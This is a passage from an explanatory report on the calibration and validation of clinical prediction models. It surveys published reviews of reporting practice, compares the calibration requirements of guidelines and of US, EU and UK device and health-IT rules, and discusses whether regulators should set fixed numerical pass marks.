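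Updating a model too often can do harm. Four of the five new UK heart surgery models remained well calibrated for over two years without any updates, and the German kidney injury models stayed stable for at least three years after their initial recalibration. Recalibrating these models every few months would mostly have adjusted them to chance variation, and each adjustment could have made the estimates worse. This is a good reason to update a model only when the error is larger than chance would explain. Hospitals still need to check calibration, because nobody could have known in advance that the kidney injury model would be stable and the sepsis model in the same hospital would not.

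Calibration is harder to check when the outcome is rare. The German community hospital could probably collect 100 cases of kidney injury within a month. The average UK heart surgery unit had about 21 deaths a year, so it would need almost five years to reach 100, and by then its patients and operations might have changed. Such a unit cannot check calibration precisely by itself. It should instead pool its data with other units and estimate its own curve with a method that also uses information from theirs.

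## Surveys of what published studies report

A hospital with no data of its own on a model has to rely on published studies. Several teams have reviewed such studies and counted how many check calibration or test the model on patients from elsewhere. Most of these reviews found that only a minority of studies do.

### Calibration since 2016

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies, found in a search of January 2016 to August 2017, that compared machine learning with logistic regression. Only 15 of them (21%) addressed calibration. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found a similar proportion in cancer research. Of 62 studies from January to early September 2019, 11 (18%) reported calibration, while 47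 (76%) reported discrimination.

*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 in all specialties. The reviewers judged whether each study had evaluated performance appropriately, which includes checking both discrimination and calibration. They found that 10% of the studies clearly had, 30% had not, and 60% gave too little information to tell. They did not count calibration separately.

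More recent reviews, such as *Survey and Evaluation of Hypertension Machine Learning Research* (2023), cover single conditions. Those from 2026 include *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. *Before Sepsis Strikes* covers sepsis after major abdominal surgery, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* covers muscle loss in old age, and *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models* covers appendicitis in children. In the table, dates up to 2019 refer to the studies, and later dates refer to the reviews.

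| Field | Date | Studies | Checked calibration | Tested on outside or later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, machine learning against logistic regression | 2016–17 | 71 | 21% | – |
| All fields | 2018–19 | 152 | – | 13% |
| Cancer prognosis | 2019 | 62 | 18% | 23% |
| Hypertension | 2023 | 63 | 40% | – |
| Cardiovascular disease | 2026 | 69 | 45% | – |
| Sarcopenia | 2026 | 28 | 36% | – |
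| Appendicitis in children | 2026 | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Sepsis after surgery | 2026 | 45 | 20% | 33% |
| Prediabetes | 2026 | 26 | A minority | 4% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 2026 | 169 | 7% | – |

These figures don't show a clear improvement. The five 2026 reviews with exact counts found calibration checks in 65 of 321 studies (20%), almost the same proportion as in 2016–17. Without the kidney review, the proportion is 35%, so whether there was an improvement depends on one field. The proportion also depends on what counts as a calibration check. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies, but some information about calibration in 12.

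Decision curves seem to be spreading. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that only one of the 71 studies from 2016–17 reported clinical utility. In the 2026 reviews, decision curves appeared in six of 28 sarcopenia studies, three of 26 prediabetes studies and none of the ten appendicitis studies.

Calibration checks are more common in some fields where most models are logistic regressions. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* (2026) found them in 20 of 24 studies of people with diabetes. Statisticians have recommended these checks for regression models for decades, so the practice may be older in those fields. But the fields also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the choice of method causes the difference.

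### How the studies check it

Ten of the 11 cancer studies that reported calibration presented a plot, and four of those also gave a slope and intercept. The remaining study used only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is still widespread in some fields. *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers* (2025) found calibration results for 22 of 33 externally validated models, 14 from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test and eight from plots. The original researchers described 20 of the 22 models as well calibrated. *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* (2026) reports that, of 15 studies, eight used the test and seven used calibration curves. Some of these studies accepted a model's calibration solely because the test was not significant, which is weak evidence of good calibration in a small sample.

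### Testing on patients from elsewhere

External validation is also uncommon and often omits calibration. Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 studies, of which 19 tested their model on a separate dataset. Only three of those 19 clearly evaluated the model's performance appropriately.

In the prediabetes review, one of the 26 studies tested its model on outside patients, and the model ranked them less accurately than it had ranked the original patients. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025) found that researchers had externally validated 22% of models, but none of the machine-learning ones.

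*Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) reports a much lower figure for nine leading medical-informatics journals. Of the 6,459 articles on machine learning they published from 2010 to 2023, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation. The proportion ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

The count came from searching titles, abstracts and keywords, not from reading the papers. The 6,459 articles include work on tasks such as outlining tumours in scans, so they are a broader group than clinical prediction studies. The search would also miss an article containing "we tested the model in a second hospital" but count one containing "external validation is still needed". The 3.7% is therefore better evidence of how rarely authors mention external validation in titles, abstracts or keywords than of how rarely they do it. Reviewers who read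 the papers found rates of external validation between 4% and 33%.

Marconi and Cabitza also report that 232 of the 239 articles appeared in the last five years of the period. The number of machine-learning articles was also growing quickly, so this does not by itself show that the proportion rose. Marconi and Cabitza want specialist journals to accept only studies that include external validation and state the uncertainty of their performance estimates.

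### Missing counts of instability and sensitivity analysis

None of the three broad reviews, by Andaur Navarro, Dhiman, and Marconi and their colleagues, counts the studies that report prediction instability or a global sensitivity analysis. Andaur Navarro and colleagues assessed bias with a standard set of questions, which includes whether researchers accounted for overfitting but not whether individual patients' estimates would change if the model were rebuilt. Their review and Dhiman's cover papers published before Riley and Collins proposed instability plots in 2023.

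The nearest figure comes from Marconi and Cabitza, who found that 17 of 6,459 articles (0.3%) mentioned uncertainty quantification, management or evaluation. Their count would miss a paper that gave every patient a bootstrap interval but used none of those phrases, so it remains unclear how often researchers make either check.

Other findings suggest that instability is common and that few studies would reveal it. Only nine of the 62 cancer studies used bootstrapping for internal validation. Those nine teams could have drawn an instability plot with little extra work by saving each rebuilt model's estimates for every patient.

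The cancer studies also had the least data per candidate attribute for the types of model that need the most. Among models with enough information to calculate it, the median number of patients with the outcome per candidate attribute was 8.0 for regression, 3.4 for other single models and 1.7 for ensembles such as random forests. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many of these patients per attribute as logistic regression.

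### What three papers call stability and sensitivity

The words "stability" and "sensitivity analysis" do appear in papers, but often with a different meaning. *Ensemble machine learning for predicting renal function decline in chronic kidney disease* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2025) describes a model developed on data from 1,200 patients. Its stability analysis reports an AUROC of 0.87 ± 0.02 across multiple runs but does not explain what changed between runs. The paper concludes that the model performs reliably in different clinical scenarios.

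This result shows that the model's average ranking ability was reproducible, but not that another run would give a patient a similar estimate. The heart-attack models built on 500 patients also had similar AUROCs, yet gave some patients very different estimates.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction*, came closer to measuring instability. They predicted deaths in hospital among 1,120 intensive care admissions of patients with lung cancer. They split the data into training and test sets with 50 different random seeds and retrained the models on each split, so the seeds changed the sample of patients as well as the random numbers in the fitting software. Their chosen model, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.814 ± 0.023.

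The researchers recorded only summary measures, although they could have applied all 50 versions of the model to every patient. Even then, the range of estimates would have been too narrow, because any two training sets shared about 70% of their patients. All the data also came from one hospital, so the repetition doesn't show how the model would perform at another.

*Supervised Machine Learning-Based Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality Following Hip Fracture* (Guzmán-Muñoz, Vásquez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) used data from 40,253 hospital stays in Chile. Its sensitivity analyses varied how the model was built by swapping which outcome counted as positive, merging rare categories of hospital ward, and changing settings such as the number of trees in a random forest. These changes can show whether a conclusion depends on arbitrary choices, but the paper gives no results for them. Swapping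 the outcome labels mainly checks the software, since a 10% risk of death is the same as a 90% chance of survival.

| Study | Calibration | Effect of changing attributes | Prediction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Slope and plot | SHAP plots only | Variation in summary measures only |
| Lung cancer | Slope and plot | SHAP plots only | Variation in summary measures only |
| Hip fracture | Left for future work | SHAP plots only | Not measured |

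The hip-fracture paper presents SHAP plots as explanations, and these are the closest it comes to a sensitivity analysis of a patient's estimate. They show, for example, that the estimated risk of death rises sharply beyond three additional illnesses. The diarrhoea study from East Africa instead called its SHAP plot a global sensitivity analysis. A survey that searched for the term would count both papers, even though neither varied the attributes systematically, so reviewers would have to read what each team did.

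### What the counts leave out

In a survey of reporting, a study with a poor calibration curve counts the same as one with a good curve. *Interpretable, internally validated prognostic modelling of cumulative clinical pregnancy* reports calibration well, even though its main model isn't ready for use. It gives a calibration slope of 0.66 for that model and 0.20 for another, and recommends recalibrating the main model before use.

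Other papers report calibration but misinterpret it. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* treats a Brier score below 0.15 as a sign of excellent calibration, though it also uses several better measures. The ovarian cancer model ADNEX would have met this threshold, with a score of 0.133, even when its risk estimates were about nine percentage points too low. A model that gave every patient the average risk would also meet it if fewer than 18% of patients had the outcome.

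Xia and colleagues interpret their calibration slope of 0.80 as underestimation at high risks, but a slope below 1 indicates overestimation there. Their calibration plot divides only 335 test patients into ten groups, so each point represents about 34 people.

Some reported intervals are so narrow that they are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues report a calibration slope of 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 0.98, based on 1,200 patients. ADNEX had a similar AUROC, but its interval, based on 894 women, was 5.5 times as wide. Narrowing it to match would take about 30 times as many patients, or roughly 27,000. A reviewer who recorded only whether a study reported calibration would miss this discrepancy.

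A study that doesn't report calibration may still have a well-calibrated model. The researchers may not have checked calibration, or they may have checked it and left out the result. If researchers are more likely to leave out poor results, the published calibration curves will make models look better calibrated than they are.

Surveys also give a model that nobody uses the same weight as one that runs in hundreds of hospitals, and they omit commercial models without a published study. Fewer than half of the 62 cancer studies explained how to use their model or provided a formula, calculator or code, so other hospitals could not have adopted most of the rest. The surveys are therefore good evidence of research habits, but they cannot show how well calibrated the models now in clinical use are.

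## What guidelines and regulators require

A research team that omits calibration usually breaks no rule, because reporting guidelines are voluntary and device law mainly covers companies that sell software. The guidelines mention calibration explicitly, while the main laws use broader words such as "accuracy", "performance" and "validity". Neither the guidelines nor these laws set a numerical limit on calibration error or require developers to rebuild a model on other samples to see how much a patient's estimate changes.

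### Reporting guidelines and appraisal tools

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, settled its 27 items through two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 respondents from 27 countries, and a consensus meeting. Four entries bear on calibration:

| Entry | What researchers should report |
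|---|---|
| 12e | "all measures and plots used (and their rationale) to evaluate model performance", with calibration as one of three examples |
| 12f | "any model updating (eg, recalibration) arising from the model evaluation" |
| 13 | After any correction for a rare outcome, "any subsequent methods to recalibrate the model" |
| 23a | Performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |

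Item 12e mentions calibration only as an example, so a paper that reports only the AUROC and gives a reason has arguably complied. The glossary does recommend a calibration plot with a smoothed curve. But Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model" and is not a tool for rating quality. It is not binding on its own, and they encourage journals to enforce it and funders to require it.

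The 27 items include neither prediction instability nor sensitivity analysis of the patient's attributes. Some items would help another team check instability, since researchers should describe every model-building step and say whether their data and code are available. But researchers can satisfy the item on data availability by stating that the data are unavailable, and then nobody else can rebuild the model.

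Assessors use *PROBAST+AI* to judge studies, answering 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. One question is whether performance was "evaluated appropriately—for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit" (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). If developers changed the proportion of patients with the outcome in their training data, as the developers of the German sepsis models did, assessors also answer whether the developers recalibrated the model afterwards.

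The answers range from "yes" to "no", but a "no" does not automatically lead to a bad rating, because assessors use their judgement. They can lower an overall rating from high to low risk of bias if a study had no external validation but used a large dataset and sound internal validation.

A rating of low risk of bias means that a study's performance figures are believable, not that the model is well calibrated. A large, careful study that found a calibration slope of 0.5 could be rated low risk, even though a hospital would have good reason to reject the model.

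PROBAST+AI has no question about instability either. The closest is whether researchers who used resampling repeated all the development steps in every resample. An instability plot requires the same procedure, but the question is meant to ensure an unbiased estimate of average performance. Other questions, about sample size and overfitting, may reduce instability indirectly.

### FUTURE-AI on robustness

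FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline, goes further on how a model reacts to its inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists its six principles as fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Under robustness, developers should list the variations a tool will meet in practice, such as differences in equipment, staff, patients and hospitals. They should then test it under those conditions, for example with stress tests.

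A sensitivity analysis can show both whether a model is robust and whether it responds when a patient worsens. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* describes robustness as resilience to variations and perturbations in a model's surroundings. To check responsiveness too, developers would have to include deteriorating patients in their stress tests, but the guideline does not require this.

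Calibration comes up under other principles. Developers should give users calibrated uncertainty estimates. Hospitals should check how well a tool works on local patients, recalibrate it if it does worse there, and audit it periodically, for example every year. These recommendations have no legal force. The experts who wrote them dropped proposals that prescribed specific methods and decided against recommending third-party evaluation because it seemed impractical on a large scale.

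### US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prediction software only if it counts as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, including that it does not analyse medical images or certain signals. Another criterion, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that professionals can "independently review the basis for the recommendations".

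The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* summarises one of the guidance's examples, in which software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can fall outside the device rules. The software becomes a device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event. On that reading, a ten-year risk model like QRISK3 could avoid FDA review, but an alarm for sepsis in the next few hours could not.

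Developers of exempt software don't have to show the FDA any evidence of calibration. To be exempt, the software must let doctors review the basis of its recommendations, but a doctor can see every attribute used to produce an estimate of 12% without learning whether 12 in 100 such patients have the outcome.

A manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA before selling software that is a device, often by showing that it is as safe and effective as a product already on the market. The FDA's detailed advice for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". It covers performance validation, risk management, labelling and monitoring after sale, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. For a device that displays a risk, calibration would naturally belong under performance validation.

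In one agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, for guidance it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that even final guidance would not be legally enforceable. On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

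A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. Final FDA guidance, which Yoo (2025) dates to August 2025 in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application. The plan describes future changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could cover recalibrating a model for each hospital, with limits on the remaining error that the company proposes and the FDA accepts.

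### US rules for health records software

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers prediction models that come with electronic health records, whether or not they are medical devices. The rule dates from 2024 and has applied to predictive tools since January 2025. Bellibatlu and colleagues say it requires showing clinicians a tool's inputs, logic and performance in subgroups. It comes from the federal health-IT office, which certifies records software. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments.

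The regulation lists facts, called source attributes, that a records company must give users about each predictive tool it supplies. They include the tool's "validity" in data from the same source as the training data and, where available, in data from elsewhere. The company must also describe how it monitors validity over time, and how often. The regulation does not name calibration as a required measure, so a company could report an AUROC alone. The company must also analyse and manage risks to reliability and robustness, but does not have to run any particular test.

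HTI-1 requires disclosure but sets no minimum performance. If a hospital adds its own model, the health record software must provide a place to record the facts that must be disclosed, but the software's developer does not have to supply them.

In December 2025, the health-IT office proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the source attributes. They bind companies until a final rule abolishing them takes effect, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them in vendor negotiations.

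### European Union

The EU AI Act sets the most explicit duties on accuracy and robustness. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it generally does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the high-risk category more broadly, as including AI used to inform clinical decisions.

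Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The manufacturer must state the level of accuracy, and the measures it used, in the instructions for use. The article does not mention calibration. A model that estimates a 5% risk for patients whose real risk is 10% is inaccurate in the ordinary sense, but its manufacturer could declare only an AUROC and say it had stated a measure of accuracy. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act does not require manufacturers to rebuild models on other samples.

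Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Each manufacturer chooses its own metrics and thresholds and defends them to an outside assessor, called a notified body.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For emergency triage software, the original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed one 2 December 2027, so the duties already apply unless the delay became law in time. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a group of products that the high-risk duties would not directly cover. If lawmakers accept that, Article 15 in its present form may never apply to most clinical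 prediction models.

The EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires software to show repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. It also requires diagnostic devices to have sufficient "accuracy, precision and stability". Neither requirement names calibration, and "stability" here refers to the finished product, not to the estimates from rebuilt models. A manufacturer that claims its software gives the probability of a disease has to demonstrate calibration as part of the software's performance. A notified body has less reason to ask about calibration if the manufacturer claims only that the software sorts patients into higher and lower risk.

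The manufacturer presents a clinical evaluation to the notified body and keeps it up to date with data collected after sale. For software in the middle and upper risk classes, the manufacturer also has to write a safety report every year or every two years, depending on the class. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients does not have to go through a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its needs, but the general requirements on safety and performance still apply.

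### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that follow older EU directives. The regulations require repeatability, reliability and performance in line with the intended use, but do not mention calibration. Much clinical software falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

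Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to collect and review data on devices in use. These data could reveal miscalibration, but only if the manufacturer obtains patients' outcomes and compares them with the model's estimates. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

### The requirements compared

| Guideline or law | Calibration | Reporting or passing | Who sets any limits | Checks after release |
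|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Named as an example | Reporting | Nobody | Only in new studies |
| PROBAST+AI | Named as an example | A rating of the study | Assessor's judgement | Only in new studies |
| FUTURE-AI | Named for uncertainty; recalibration if local results are worse | Recommendation | Developers and hospitals | Periodic audits |
| FDA device review | Implied by "performance" | Passing | Manufacturer proposes, FDA judges | Monitoring and pre-agreed changes |
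| US HTI-1 rule | Implied by "validity" | Reporting | Nobody | Company must describe its monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Implied by "accuracy" | Passing | Manufacturer, in advance | Required |
| EU device regulation | Implied by "performance" | Passing | Manufacturer proposes, notified body judges | Required |
| UK device rules | Implied by "performance" | Passing, often self-declared | Manufacturer | Required |

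The documents that explicitly mention calibration have the least legal force. Those that can be used to keep a product off the market only imply it through a general term, so whether anyone examines a calibration curve depends on what the manufacturer claims and what the reviewer asks.

Manufacturers have most of the legal duties to monitor a product after release, while hospitals hold the outcome data. A company can track complaints and malfunctions from its own records, but it cannot tell that patients with an estimated 12% risk of death are dying at a rate of 20% unless hospitals share that data.

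### The dispute over fixed pass marks

Bellibatlu and colleagues want models to meet numerical limits before anyone tests them in patient care. They argue that existing standards specify what a study should report but not how good the results must be, so a developer can comply fully while reporting poor performance. They also prefer a pass-or-fail verdict to a continuous score, which can leave it unclear whether a model has met the standard.

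As support, they cite Raji and Buolamwini, who found that companies corrected biased AI systems after researchers published figures that named the companies. This is evidence for publishing results, but it doesn't show that a pass mark would have achieved more.

A stronger argument for pass marks is that they commit people in advance. A developer who has spent two years on a model will find reasons to accept a calibration slope of 0.7, and so may a hospital that has paid for it. Fixing the number beforehand makes that harder, and it also gives a small hospital without a statistician a standard to demand from a vendor.

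Others object to relying on a threshold before release. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that regulators and hospitals should judge models on how performance varies between patients and whether it lasts, "not simply on whether a model crossed a prespecified benchmark before release". Moons and colleagues also favour judgement in PROBAST+AI, which gives assessors questions and no cutoffs. Two US trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, have asked the FDA for requirements that differ by type of device, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance*. They were objecting to a one-size-fits-all approach in general, not to calibration limits, but their objection would apply to a single calibration limit for every model.

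A single limit on average calibration error ignores context. A limit of 0.05 would have excluded the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, which was useful to surgeons despite its miscalibration. The same limit would admit a model with an average error of 0.02, even if all of that error affected patients close to the decision threshold.

Sample size is a harder problem because chance alone can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a regulator required the ratio of observed to expected deaths to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The average UK heart surgery unit has about 21 deaths a year. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the annual number of deaths would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the unit would fall outside the limits roughly one year in four. If the regulator required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within the limits, the unit would need about three and a half years of data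 to pass, even if its observed ratio were exactly 1.

Until then, Bellibatlu and colleagues would call the result "inconclusive". This keeps a good model from failing by chance, but someone still has to decide whether the unit may use it in the meantime.

Developers can also game a fixed limit. They can lower the expected calibration error by using fewer groups or by recalibrating the model on the same patients used to test it. They can also test the model in ten hospitals and submit the best result. The regulator would also need a second limit, on discrimination or net benefit, to exclude models that give every patient the average risk. Rules about the groups, the smoother, the choice of hospitals and the separation of recalibration and test data would prevent most of these tricks, but they would make the standard much longer than one number.

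These objections apply more strongly to a single numerical limit for all models than to a limit that a team sets in advance for one model and one use, taking into account the decision threshold and the available data. The AI Act and the FDA's change plans both follow the second approach. However, the manufacturer proposes the limit and has an interest in a lenient one, so this approach relies heavily on the reviewer to judge whether the limit is strict enough.

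Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, suggest that developers measure a model's calibration, uncertainty and robustness before any clinical evaluation, and show how its error rate changes as it withholds more of its uncertain estimates. Clinicians would then help choose the threshold for withholding an estimate. This would give the people who bear the consequences a say, but a hospital would still have to find clinicians with the time and training to set the threshold.
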